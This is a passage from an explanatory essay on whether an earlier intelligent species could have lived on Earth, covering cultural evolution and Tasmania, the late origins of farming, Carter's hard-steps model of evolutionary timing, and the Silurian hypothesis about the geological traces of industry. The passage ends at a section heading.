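In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers learned to make flour from nardoo, a local fern, but apparently left out some of the steps that make it safe to eat. They grew weaker even though they ate plenty of it. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

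The explorers were as intelligent as their hosts and had some of the best equipment of the time, but they lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over many generations. Boyd and Richerson make the same point by comparing the !Kung of the Kalahari desert, the Inuit of the Arctic and the Ache of the Paraguayan forest. All three peoples have the same kind of brain, but each survives by using a very different set of learned skills that no individual could invent alone.

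Culture also affects how people think. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported in 2011 on deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a sign language and communicated with their own gestures. They had jobs and handled money, but they couldn't reliably match the number of objects in two groups when each group had more than three. Exact counting seems to depend on a list of number words or signs that people have to learn from others.

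In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but far better on tests of learning from others. The comparison isn't perfect, since human experimenters tested all three species and children's reasoning improves greatly after the age of two. But the results fit the idea that much of the gap between adult humans and other apes comes from what humans learn.

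Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, human artifacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with no cultural learning and limited cognitive abilities. A termite mound, for example, is more elaborate than a stone hand axe. Simple artifacts are therefore poor evidence of simple minds, which supports the objection.

The importance of culture can also count against the objection. If people need culture even to count beyond three, a species without culture might have had the potential for human-level cognition but never developed it. A lost species would be more plausible if it had a rich culture of spoken knowledge but could not make durable things.

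### Can a species lose its skills?

Even a species with cumulative culture might not keep what it has learned. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, models a population in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people get lucky or make a useful mistake and do better. The more people there are, the more likely it is that somebody will surpass the old master, and the next generation will then copy that person. The average change in skill per generation is

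Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves only if *N*, the number of people who learn from one another, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). Here *α* measures how far a typical copy falls short, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn, and *β* measures how much the copies vary. If *N* is too small, skill declines until people are left with something easier to copy.

For a difficult skill with α = 8 and β = 1, the threshold is about 1,670 people. In a population of 4,000, average skill rises by about 0.87 per generation. If the population falls to 1,000, average skill declines by about 0.52 per generation, even though nobody has become less intelligent. A simpler skill with α = 5 has a threshold of 83 people, so it would keep improving in both populations.

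Henrich designed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Excavations suggest that the difference arose partly because the Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At one site, bone tools fell from one for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago to one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago, and disappeared soon afterwards. Fish bones also disappear from the sites about 3,800 years ago. The cold climate doesn't seem to be the reason, since the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, had nets, bows and sewn clothing.

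In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and the example. They argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where everyone copies only a parent, or copies whatever most people do, larger populations do not become more skilled. A shrinking population could also keep its skills by practising more.

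Some researchers say archaeologists can be sure that Tasmanians lost one technology only in the case of bone points, which people made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after they gave these up, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. Others have suggested that the early fish bones found in Tasmania came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished.

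Later that year, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best performer only some of the time, skills change more slowly, but the threshold stays the same. They also said that little depends on the Tasmanian case, which is one example among many.

The wider evidence is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found richer and more complex toolkits in the larger ones. But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside a rival explanation, and only two found that population size mattered. Henrich and colleagues answer that the number of people in a group is the wrong measure, because hunter-gatherers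 often learn from neighboring groups. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test.

Experimental results are also mixed. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups were better at keeping or improving skills. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2019 experiment with paper planes, designs improved over the generations when each person saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four. People working alone improved about as much as those who saw one plane, so the task may have been too easy for culture to make much difference.

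A better-documented loss occurred among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks and bows, and the survivors went without both for decades, until Inuit from Baffin Island brought the skills back. This shows that intelligent people can lose valuable technology and fail to reinvent it, though it doesn't confirm Henrich's formula, because the experts died suddenly.

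If Henrich's mechanism is roughly right, the effect could be much stronger in other species. An animal that learns only from its mother has an N of about one. Henrich points to a study of orangutans and chimpanzees in which groups had more local customs when their members spent more time with animals outside their close family. Food shortages and free time made no difference in the study. A clever species that lived in small, isolated groups might therefore keep inventing tools and losing them.

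### The long wait for farming

Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so our species has spent about 96 percent of its roughly 300,000 years without it. This delay is evidence that a human mind is not enough for civilisation, if early humans had minds like ours. Skulls can't show whether they did, but the history of farming gives a minimum age for such minds.

People started farming independently in at least six regions, including southwest Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. The ancestors of New Guineans and southwest Asians had separated by about 50,000 years ago. Since descendants of both groups invented farming, their common ancestors were probably intelligent enough to do it. In that case, humans had the necessary intelligence nearly 40,000 years, and perhaps much longer, before anyone farmed.

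One possible explanation for the delay is that people farmed only when there were too many of them to live by hunting and gathering, or enough of them to keep complex skills alive. But human populations can grow quickly on this timescale. At a tenth of a percent per year, 10,000 people become 10 million in about 7,000 years. If crowding alone led to farming, farming should have begun much earlier.

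Another explanation is that farming required knowledge that took a long time to build up. At Ohalo II, a campsite in Israel, people gathered and ground wild cereals about 23,000 years ago, more than 10,000 years before farming was established in the region. Knowledge may also accumulate faster as it grows. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) models groups that combine their inventions into new ones when they meet. Some of these inventions allow the population to grow, so small differences in population size have large effects. But the time needed to build up knowledge doesn't explain why peoples on different continents, with no contact between them, would all reach the necessary level at nearly the same time.

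Climate could explain why farming began when it did. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible during the last ice age. The air was dry and held about a third less carbon dioxide, which slows plant growth. The climate also swung sharply within a human lifetime, so a crop that did well for one generation might fail for the next. About 11,700 years ago, the climate became warmer and much more stable worldwide. Farming began in southwest Asia soon afterwards, in China and Mexico within two or three thousand years, and in New Guinea by about 7,000 years ago.

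Farming began separately in southwest Asia, China and New Guinea within the last 12,000 years, and this timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. People have lived in those regions for very roughly 48,000 years. If farming had been equally likely to begin at any time in that period, the chance of all three starts falling in the last 12,000 years would be (1/4)³, or one in 64. This calculation leaves out the Americas, where people arrived much later. Growing populations could explain some of the clustering, but a worldwide change in climate is the simplest common cause.

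But climate can't be the whole explanation. Our species already existed during another warm period about 125,000 years ago, and no sign of farming survives from it. Perhaps there were too few people, or they didn't yet know enough about plants. Most likely, population and knowledge made farming possible, and the stable climate then allowed it to begin in several places.

The repeated origins of farming suggest that it is not a very improbable step for humans in a favorable climate, and that an unfavorable climate can hold back a fully intelligent species for tens of thousands of years. A species that lived and died out within a long cold period might never have farmed, whatever its abilities. But humans made stone tools and fires throughout the delay, so a species that made neither would also have faced some other obstacle, such as a life in the sea or a body without grasping limbs.

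Human-level cognition may therefore not be enough to produce technology, and the objection to the hard-paths hypothesis depends on its not being enough. An earlier intelligent species could then have existed without technology, but this is not evidence that one evolved. The valleys in the path to cumulative culture may even be evidence against it. If minds like ours develop only where there is already a rich culture to learn from, whatever makes such culture rare also makes those minds rare.

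## What does the timing of human evolution say about how improbable it was?

Life has existed on Earth for about four billion years, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet too hot for animals in roughly another billion. Humans therefore evolved late in Earth's habitable lifetime, and some researchers conclude that evolution needed at least one very lucky step to produce them. However, humans evolved early in the time available to animals. If luck was necessary, most of it was probably needed long ago, for the origin of life or of complex cells, rather than for the step from clever animals to humans. The evidence for this last point is fairly weak, because it depends on the date from which the time available to animals is counted.

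### Three lengths of time

In 1983 Carter compared three lengths of time. The first is the time from Earth's formation to the appearance of humans, a little under 5 billion years. The second is the time available, which he took to be the 10 billion years for which the Sun burns hydrogen. The third is the average time evolution would need to produce observers like us on an Earth-like planet that lasted forever. Nobody knows this average, but it must be much shorter than the time available, about the same, or much longer.

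If the average time intelligence takes to evolve were much shorter than the time available, say 100 million years, observers would usually appear on young planets, and we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter rejected this possibility because, in words that Mills and colleagues quote, "it is hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. If the average were about the same as the time available, that would be a strange coincidence, because the pace of evolution depends on mutation and selection, the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear fusion, and the two have no obvious connection.

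Carter concluded that observers probably take much longer to evolve, on average, than the time available. If so, the stars of most suitable planets would burn out before any observers evolved. The few observers that did evolve must have done so before their star burned out, however long the process takes on average. Their evolution would probably have taken a large part of the star's lifetime, as ours has.

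### The arithmetic of hard steps

Carter supposed that the path to observers includes *n* hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) uses a die to illustrate what makes a step hard. Getting two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws but counts as hard with a dozen, when the chance is about 24 percent.

If a hard step happens at a constant low rate *λ*, the chance that it happens within a time *t* is close to *λt*. The chance that two such steps both happen within that time is about λ₁t × λ₂t, and they happen in the right order in half of those cases. With *n* steps there are n! possible orders (1 × 2 × … × n), only one of which is right, so

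P(all n steps by time t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ / n!

Doubling the time doubles the chance of completing one hard step, but multiplies the chance of completing five by 32. Successes therefore crowd towards the end of the time available, *T*. Among planets that complete all the steps before *T*, the share that finish by time *t* is (t/T)ⁿ, because the unknown rates cancel out. Their average finishing time is nT/(n + 1), so the average time left over is

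T / (n + 1)

We can estimate *n* by setting this equal to the time Earth actually has left, which gives the time used divided by the time left. Carter's original figures were 10 billion years in total with 5 billion left, so n = 1, and he proposed one or two hard steps. Later climate models suggested that Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life long before the Sun runs out of hydrogen. If the total is 5.5 billion years and 1 billion are left, n is about 4.5.

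The data allow a wide range around this best fit. With a single hard step, humans would be equally likely to arrive at any point, so there would be about an 18 percent chance of their having a billion years or less remaining. With 15 hard steps, the chance of their having a billion years or more remaining would be about 5 percent, since (4.5/5.5)¹⁵ ≈ 0.05. The estimate also depends on the climate model. Mills and colleagues cite forecasts that Earth will remain habitable for another 1 to 1.9 billion years, and the longer figure would lower the best fit for n to about 2.4.

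Watson (2008) gave a best guess of four hard steps, Carter's later paper gave a range of four to eight, and David Waltham found that up to 12 were compatible with the timing. But hundreds of hard steps are very unlikely. A path with 100 of them would leave an average of 54 million years before Earth became uninhabitable, and the chance of a billion years or more remaining would be about two in a billion. So human intelligence probably didn't depend on a long series of changes that were each expected to take longer than Earth's lifetime.

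### Should the steps be evenly spaced?

In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out that, under the model, all the hard steps should take about equally long on average on planets that produce observers, even if some steps are far harder than others. The time left after the last step should be similar.

In the rare cases where two hard steps both happen while a planet is habitable, their waiting times look much the same, even if one step is far harder than the other. Suppose that one step takes 50 billion years on average and another takes 50 trillion, on a planet that stays habitable for 5.5 billion. The easier step is only about 10 percent less likely to happen in the last year of that period than in the first, and the harder one is almost equally likely to happen in any year.

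Hanson's result weakens the popular argument that life must start easily because it started early on Earth. Even if the origin of life normally takes a trillion years, observers will exist only on planets where it happened quickly enough to leave time for them to evolve.

In a later paper, Carter tested the model against the fossil record, using a list of major transitions from the palaeontologist J. William Schopf. The list starts with the origin of life, followed by photosynthetic bacteria about 3.5 billion years ago, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) by 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction about 1.2 billion years ago, large animals about 0.6 billion years ago, and finally humans. Carter thought that five hard steps fitted best if all of these transitions happened on Earth, or six if life began on Mars.

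Mills and colleagues, who doubt the model, concede that the record seems to fit it. Their list of the most popular candidates includes the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans. The gaps between these events average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

However, this regularity is weaker evidence than it looks. The model predicts gaps that are equal on average, but they should vary widely on any one planet. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, all four gaps between steps would be at least half a billion years long only about one time in ten. The observed gaps are therefore somewhat more even than the model predicts, possibly because researchers chose the steps in hindsight, and a list of landmarks in the history of life tends to include some from each period.

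The model can also fit uneven gaps. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, added to it disasters that can undo a step. If disasters harm complex life more than simple life, the hard steps bunch towards the present. That might explain why complexity has increased so much in the last 500 million years. But a model that can fit both even and bunched steps is difficult to test by their spacing.

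### How long would each step normally take?

Carter's method assumes that some steps are hard and estimates how many there are. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead chose up to four transitions and used their dates to estimate how long each would take on average. They counted time from 4.2 billion years ago, dated the origin of life to 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes to 1.8 billion and sexual reproduction to 1.2 billion, and placed human intelligence at the present. They assumed that Earth would stay habitable for another billion years. They left out multicellular life because it has evolved more than 40 times.

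Their method is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior (how plausible each answer seems before looking at the data) and updates it. The prior gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of the average wait, so a wait of 1 to 10 million years was as plausible as one of 1 to 10 trillion years. The shortest wait they allowed was about the time a bacterium takes to divide, and the longest was 10¹⁰ billion years.

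They then calculated how well each set of average waits explains the dates. If step *i* takes *βᵢ* on average and actually took *tᵢ*, and Earth is habitable for a time *L*, the likelihood is

[(1/β₁)e^(−t₁/β₁) × … × (1/βₙ)e^(−tₙ/βₙ)] / P(all n steps happen within L)

The denominator corrects for the observation selection effect, because nobody could observe a planet where the steps took too long. As the average waits grow, the numerator and denominator shrink together, and the likelihood levels off at n!/Lⁿ instead of falling to zero.

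The dates can rule out fast transitions, but they can't distinguish slow ones from astronomically slow ones. Suppose there was only one step, and it took 4.2 billion of the 5.2 billion years available. The step almost certainly doesn't take 100 million years on average, because the chance of so long a wait would then be less than one in 10¹⁸. But averages of 10 billion and 10 trillion years fit the date almost equally well.

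The table shows how much weight Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' calculation gives to different chances of completing every step while Earth is habitable. Each cell lists the weight before and then after taking the dates into account.

| Transitions included | Chance above 1 in 100 | Chance above 1 in 10¹² | Chance above 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
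| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% → 0.22% | 51% → 5.9% | 84% → 30% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

If the chance were 1 in 10²⁴, we would expect about one success among all the stars in the observable universe. The model with four transitions gives an 89 percent probability that the true chance is even lower. But the probability was already 29 percent under the prior alone, so part of the result comes from the choice of prior.

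Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked how far they would have to change the prior to get a different answer. With three transitions, they would have to rule out average waits of more than about 6 billion years before it became reasonable to give even odds that the chance of life and intelligence arising was above 10 percent. They consider that limit unrealistically low, because if a step needs a specific combination of many parts, the number of combinations to search can be enormous. For instance, a protein of 300 units has more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes.

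Whether this comparison applies to intelligence depends on whether there was a gradual path to it. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argue that human language rests on a single mental operation, which combines two items into a set and can be repeated on the result. If that operation required several mutations that were useless on their own, the average wait for it could be immense. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argue that selection built up language gradually, as it did the eye. In that case, a prior that gives serious weight to waits of trillions of years would be far too pessimistic. The dates cannot settle the hard-paths hypothesis, because what they imply depends on a prior about how hard intelligence is to evolve, which is the question the hypothesis is meant to answer.

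The result also depends on Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' assumption that our own existence is no evidence of how common intelligent life is. Under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, we should favour possible universes in proportion to how many observers they contain. A universe with 10 billion civilisations would then be a billion times more likely to be ours than one with 10, other things being equal. The researchers acknowledge that this would overturn their conclusion, but object that it would also make us nearly certain, without any evidence from astronomy, that the universe is enormous or infinite.

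One of the paper's predictions, that something makes planets around red dwarf stars far worse for complex life than Earth, is easier to check. Red dwarfs last about a trillion years, or some 200 times as long as Earth's habitable period. If their planets were as suitable for life as Earth, a path with two hard steps would be about 200², or 40,000, times as likely to succeed there, and a path with four would be more than a billion times as likely. We would then expect to find ourselves orbiting a red dwarf, but we don't. The flares that red dwarfs often produce may be the reason their planets are less suitable.

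Lineweaver reviewed the paper for Inference and compared evolution to a crow solving puzzles in a 50-minute experiment. The crow solves the origin of life near the start and human-like intelligence after 40 minutes. He objects that we can learn about crows elsewhere from this only if there are crows elsewhere. Eukaryotes, sex and human-like intelligence are transitions in our own lineage, and life on another planet might go through different ones. He compares the calculation to predicting when other planets will go through the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation. But he doesn't think human-like intelligence is common, so he is criticizing the method more than the conclusion.

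A more important limitation for the question of earlier intelligent species on Earth is that every animal that ever lived had ancestors that had already passed through the origins of life, eukaryotes and sex. If those transitions account for all the improbability, intelligent life could be extremely rare in the universe and still easy for animals to evolve. The hard-paths hypothesis therefore needs evidence about the later steps, from animals to human-level intelligence.

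### Did the environment set the pace?

Carter could think of no reason for a long delay, but Mills and colleagues propose one. They suggest that there may have been no hard steps at all, and that each major transition happened fairly soon after Earth's environment became able to support it. Their main example of an environmental limit is oxygen.

Earth's air had almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of the planet's history. Oxygen became a permanent part of the atmosphere between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, but it probably stayed at a small fraction of today's level for more than a billion years. It settled near the present level only about 420 to 400 million years ago. The table compares these changes with what different forms of life need.

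| Development | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air reliably had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001 to 0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1% | Disputed, but not before about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Long-term human life | 53 to 59% | About 400 million years ago |
| Open fire | About 88% | About 400 million years ago |

The figure for human life comes from the highest places where people live permanently. On these estimates, people could not have lived on Earth for the first 91 percent of its history, which would explain why we don't find ourselves on a young planet. An animal with a different body might have managed with less oxygen, but before about 400 million years ago it would have had trouble keeping a fire going, even on land.

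Mills and colleagues write that they "do not claim to have successfully falsified the hard-steps model". They say their alternative requires that the early transitions were not improbable themselves and that the environment changed in a fairly predictable way. In some models, oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had evolved. If its rise instead depended on an unlikely geological event, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological rather than biological.

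Carter considered an earlier version of the oxygen argument in his 2007 paper. Following Schopf, he suggested that oxygen rose because of a hard step, the evolution of sexual reproduction. In this account, sexual reproduction sped up evolution and produced many new forms of life. More carbon was buried in their remains, which left more oxygen in the air. He also pointed out that if we count time only from when there was enough oxygen, the hard-steps model still applies to that shorter period.

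With Mills and colleagues' dates, this shorter period would be about 1.4 billion years, of which 0.4 billion have passed. The best estimate of *n* is then 0.4, so the timing gives no reason to believe in a hard step after oxygen reached its present level, but it doesn't rule one out. With one hard step, humans would arrive this early about 29 percent of the time, and with two, about 8 percent.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a similar idea. In one version of their model, land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. This made fast transitions more plausible, but more than 60 percent of the weight still went to a chance of intelligent life below 1 in 10¹², because the dates couldn't exclude very slow transitions.

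Hanson replied to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a blog post he updated in February 2025. He distinguishes four kinds of step. Life may have to wait for a condition to change, or for a process that takes a roughly fixed time. It may have to keep trying until it finds a rare solution, as in Carter's model. Or it may get only one try, after which it stays forever in whatever state it reached. Hanson grants that each known transition might have had to wait for the right conditions. But he thinks it would then be a remarkable coincidence that they are so evenly spaced and that the time left is about the same as the gaps between them.

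Hanson's other objection is that we see no sign of civilisations spreading between the stars. If there were no hard steps before humans, something else must explain this, such as a one-try step that most planets fail or a barrier still ahead of us. The objection is fair, but it applies only to civilisations that expand visibly through space, and a galaxy could contain many intelligent species that never do.

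His point about spacing is less persuasive, since the gaps are more regular than Carter's model predicts. His point about the time remaining is stronger, because Mills and colleagues explain why humans could not have come much earlier, but not why the conditions became right within about a billion years of Earth becoming uninhabitable. They suggest that Earth may have changed slowly compared with other planets. Astronomers could test their explanation by examining the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Oxygen-rich air should be common on older Earth-like planets if Mills and colleagues are right, but rare if the origin of life or photosynthesis is a hard step.

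### Were humans early for an animal?

Humans look much less late when their arrival is measured against the period in which animals can exist. On one set of estimates, animals appeared about 580 million years ago and could last for another 1.2 billion years, which means humans arrived about a third of the way through. If the path from the first animals to humans had contained one hard step, an arrival this early would happen about 33 percent of the time. The chance falls to 11 percent with two hard steps and 3 percent with three. The timing is therefore evidence against several hard steps in animal evolution, but is quite compatible with one.

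The case for an easy last step is stronger if we measure time from the appearance of social, tool-using animals. The eight living groups of such animals acquired their abilities mostly in the last 100 million years, and animals like them could survive for more than another billion years. Humans would then have appeared in roughly the first tenth of the time available.

A gradual build-up could explain both why clever animals took so long to evolve and why there are so many now. Suppose each lineage's intelligence drifts up or down at random over millions of years. It can't fall below zero but has no obvious upper limit, so the most intelligent species of each age will tend to be more intelligent than those before. Having more lineages also gives more chances for one to become unusually intelligent. Some palaeontologists think the number of species has grown roughly exponentially since the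 Cambrian, with setbacks from mass extinctions. If so, the chance that human-level intelligence will evolve in a given million years has been rising all along.

In this picture, no single step has to be very unlikely. Intelligence took hundreds of millions of years because it depended on many earlier developments, such as complex nervous systems and ecosystems rich enough to feed large brains. Flowering plants may have helped by increasing the food supply on land. Carter's model assumes instead that a step has the same chance of happening in every year once the previous step is complete.

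The fossil data fit the build-up model only loosely. In 1983 Dale Russell fitted a curve to the highest EQ known from each period. The curve doubles about every 51 million years but reaches only about 2.6 at the present, below dolphins and far below the human figure of about 7. If extended, it would reach the human figure about 75 million years from now. A random process will sometimes get ahead of its trend, but the curve alone does not make humans look inevitable. Random drift alone seems too slow to produce a curve this steep, so the growing number of lineages matters to the model.

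To judge how improbable human-level intelligence was, we need to know how long all the clever lineages, including those that never reached it, had existed before one did. Supporters of the build-up model also point to the speed of the human line, which took less than 10 million years to go from an ape's abilities to ours, while the major transitions that Carter considered were hundreds of millions of years apart. This comparison is misleading because an unlikely change can still happen quickly, just as a lottery winner gets rich overnight.

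Under the build-up model, human-level intelligence is fairly likely to evolve in the next hundred million years, even if humans disappear. But it was unlikely to evolve 200 million years ago, when there were fewer lineages and their brains were smaller. Human-level intelligence could therefore evolve easily from today's animals even if no earlier species reached it.

### A likelihood ratio for the last step

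In an online discussion of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' paper, a participant tried to quantify the evidence from this early arrival. The participant compared two hypotheses about what happened after the last common ancestor of humans and dolphins, which lived very roughly 100 million years ago.

On the "easy" hypothesis, steady progress leads to human-level intelligence after some fixed but unknown time. The "hard" hypothesis also has an unknown minimum time, but after that, human-level intelligence also requires an event with a tiny chance of happening in any given year. Both hypotheses take as given that humans evolved and assume that animals have about a billion years left.

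If human-level intelligence evolves easily, it could have taken any length of time up to the 100 million years it actually took, so the chance of its taking 100 million, to the nearest million, is about 1 in 100. If it is hard to evolve, the lucky event it required could have happened at almost any time in the whole period, so the chance that it happened when it did is about 1 in 1,000. The actual date is therefore about ten times as likely if human-level intelligence evolves easily.

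Someone who began with even odds that the last step was easy should then be about 91 percent confident that it was, while someone who began at 1 percent should rise only to about 9 percent. The update is smaller if animals might have much less time left. Giving a 20 percent probability to a total period of only 200 million years reduces the likelihood ratio from about 10 to about 4.5.

The starting point matters even more. If *t* is the time that humans took and *T* is the total time available, the ratio is approximately

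1 / ln(T / (T − t))

The table applies this formula to several starting points, with 1,000 million years left in each case.

| The clock starts with | Time taken (million years) | Ratio in favour of "easy" |
|---|---|---|
| The split from chimpanzees | 7 | 140 |
| Clever parrots | 35 | 29 |
| The common ancestor with dolphins | 100 | 10 |
| Vertebrates on land | 340 | 3.4 |
| The first animals | 580 | 2.2 |

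The figure of 140 is nearly worthless as evidence about animals in general. Any species that reaches human-level intelligence will have had an ancestor shortly beforehand that was almost as intelligent, so counting from that ancestor guarantees a short wait. At most, the figure suggests that the step from that ancestor was easy, while the hard part may have been producing such an ancestor. A better starting point is when the first lineage became clever enough for the last step to be possible. If parrots were clever enough, the ratio is about 29, but nobody knows whether they were.

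The same difficulty came up in the discussion, where participants used "pretty smart" to describe the animals that might go on to evolve human-level intelligence. One participant doubted that the argument could work with such a vague category, which might include dolphins, crows, elephants, octopuses, seals, tigers and even some dogs. He expected many species to become pretty smart and then advance no further.

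The reply was that the exact definition matters less than it seems. Suppose that three groups have become pretty smart so far and that about 30 will do so before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If only one group in hundreds went on to reach human-level intelligence, it would be surprising for one of the first three to do so. A looser definition might give 30 groups so far, but it would also raise the expected total to about 300. Humans would still come from the first tenth, so the evidence that the last step is easy would be about as strong.

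This reply works if pretty smart animals keep appearing at a constant or rising rate and began to appear only recently. Whether they began recently often depends on how "pretty smart" is defined. If any animal with a brain and some ability to learn counts, the first ones appeared in or before the Cambrian, and the ratio falls to about 2. A stricter definition gives a higher ratio, but we can infer less from it about how hard the rest of the path was.

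The starting point also depends on extinct species. An animal as clever as a parrot that lived 200 million years ago would lower the ratio to about 5.5, because it would mean that clever animals existed long before one reached human-level intelligence. An extinct species that had independently reached that level would have the opposite effect. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note, a second independent success rules out the most extreme waiting times, which no calculation from a single arrival date can do.

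## Would we find traces of an earlier technological species?

If an earlier species had burned fuel, smelted metal and thrown away plastic on the scale that humans do, it would probably have left a layer in the rock that geologists could recognise. They have found no such layer, which makes an earlier industrial civilisation unlikely, though not impossible. A farming society would be much harder to detect after a few million years. A species that made only stone tools might escape notice even if someone found one of its tools, because simple tools look much like naturally broken stones.

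### The Silurian hypothesis

In 2017 the astrophysicist Adam Frank visited the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt at NASA to ask whether civilisations on other planets would change their climates. According to *If another advanced civilization lived on Earth before us, would we know?* (Paddison, 2026), Frank said that of course there had been no other civilisations on Earth, and Schmidt asked how he knew. In *The Silurian hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) then worked out what traces an industrial civilisation would leave after millions of years and whether anyone could distinguish them from the traces of natural events.

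Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank took the name "Silurian hypothesis" from the intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*. They define an industrial civilisation as one that harnesses external sources of energy on a global scale. They consider only the period from about 400 million years ago, when complex life had established itself on land, to about 4 million years ago. Their scope excludes societies without industry and probably any species that lived in the ocean. They "strongly doubt" that an earlier industrial civilisation existed. In a blog post, Schmidt added that the real Silurian period was too early for complex life on land.

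### Why cities and objects rarely survive

Cities cover less than 1 percent of Earth's surface, and few land surfaces last long. Rain and rivers wear them down, sediment buries them, and the movement of tectonic plates crumples them into mountains. The oldest large surviving land surface, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Geologists can see older surfaces only where a cliff, mine or borehole happens to cut through them. Mud on the deep-sea floor is less exposed to erosion, but the floor itself sinks back into Earth's interior as new crust forms, so its oldest sediments date from about 170 million years ago.

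Bones are not much better evidence. Dinosaurs lived for about 180 million years, and people have found only a few thousand near-complete skeletons. If there are 4,000, we have about two skeletons for every 100,000 years, from thousands of species. Schmidt and Frank therefore think that a species as short-lived as ours might not appear among the known fossils. Complex objects are rare even from recent times. The Antikythera mechanism, a geared Greek device from about 205 BCE, is the only known object of its kind from before the Renaissance.

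Schmidt and Frank conclude that nobody is likely to find the objects or bones of a civilisation more than about 4 million years old. In Scientific American's *Could an Industrial Prehuman Civilization Have Existed on Earth before Ours?*, Frank gave a shorter limit of "a couple of million years".

The geologist Jan Zalasiewicz told Paddison that they underestimate both how much humans have changed the planet and how well fossilisation works. The dinosaur comparison seems too pessimistic. It counts near-complete skeletons, when a few teeth can identify a species, and no large dinosaur species is likely to have numbered eight billion, as humans do. Human objects are more numerous still. *What the archaeologists of the future will discover about us* (Kelleher, 2026) notes that manufacturers have sold almost 150 billion of one model of ballpoint pen. Each has a tiny ball of tungsten carbide, a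 compound that does not occur in nature and barely wears or corrodes. Spread evenly over the planet, the balls would number nearly 300 per square kilometre. A one-millimetre ball is easy to overlook, but palaeontologists routinely sieve rock for smaller fossils.

### How long will our own remains last?

Zalasiewicz and the palaeontologist Sarah Gabbott wrote a book on this question, *Discarded* (2025). Nobody can run an experiment for millions of years, so they look for natural materials that resemble artificial ones. Gabbott told Scientific American, in *Future Paleontologists Will Understand Modern Humans through Our 'Technofossils'*, that some green algae make a polymer almost identical to polyethylene, and that this polymer survives unchanged in rocks 48 million years old. Concrete is chemically close to limestone and shale, which last far longer. Modern buildings will crumble soon after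 people abandon them, but humans have made enough concrete to cover Earth to a depth of two millimetres, so some of the rubble should survive.

Whether an object survives depends largely on where it ends up. *Discarded*, Dawe's (2026) review of the book, mentions quick burial away from oxygen as especially favourable. Many landfills and sinking cities on river deltas provide these conditions. New Orleans may leave an outline of its drains and foundations, whereas a city in the mountains will wash away. Industrial waste can turn to rock without deep burial. *Industrial waste is turning to rock in just decades, research reveals* (University of Glasgow, 2025) describes a bank of steel slag on the English coast that had hardened around an aluminium can tab made no earlier than 1989.

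The main doubt is whether plastic would last. Maurer-Jones and Kalita (2026), in *We See That Plastics Are Persistent*, write that plastics may not last as long as early reports suggested. Those reports mostly concern plastic in today's environment, though, and a future geologist would need only a small remainder. Manufacturers had made about 9.2 billion tonnes by 2017, according to *Sedimentology of plastics*, and over three-quarters of it has become waste in landfills and the natural environment. If all but a thousandth of that waste decayed, nearly 7 million tonnes would be left. Erosion can also expose a landfill after tens of millions of years and destroy its contents.

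### What industry leaves in mud

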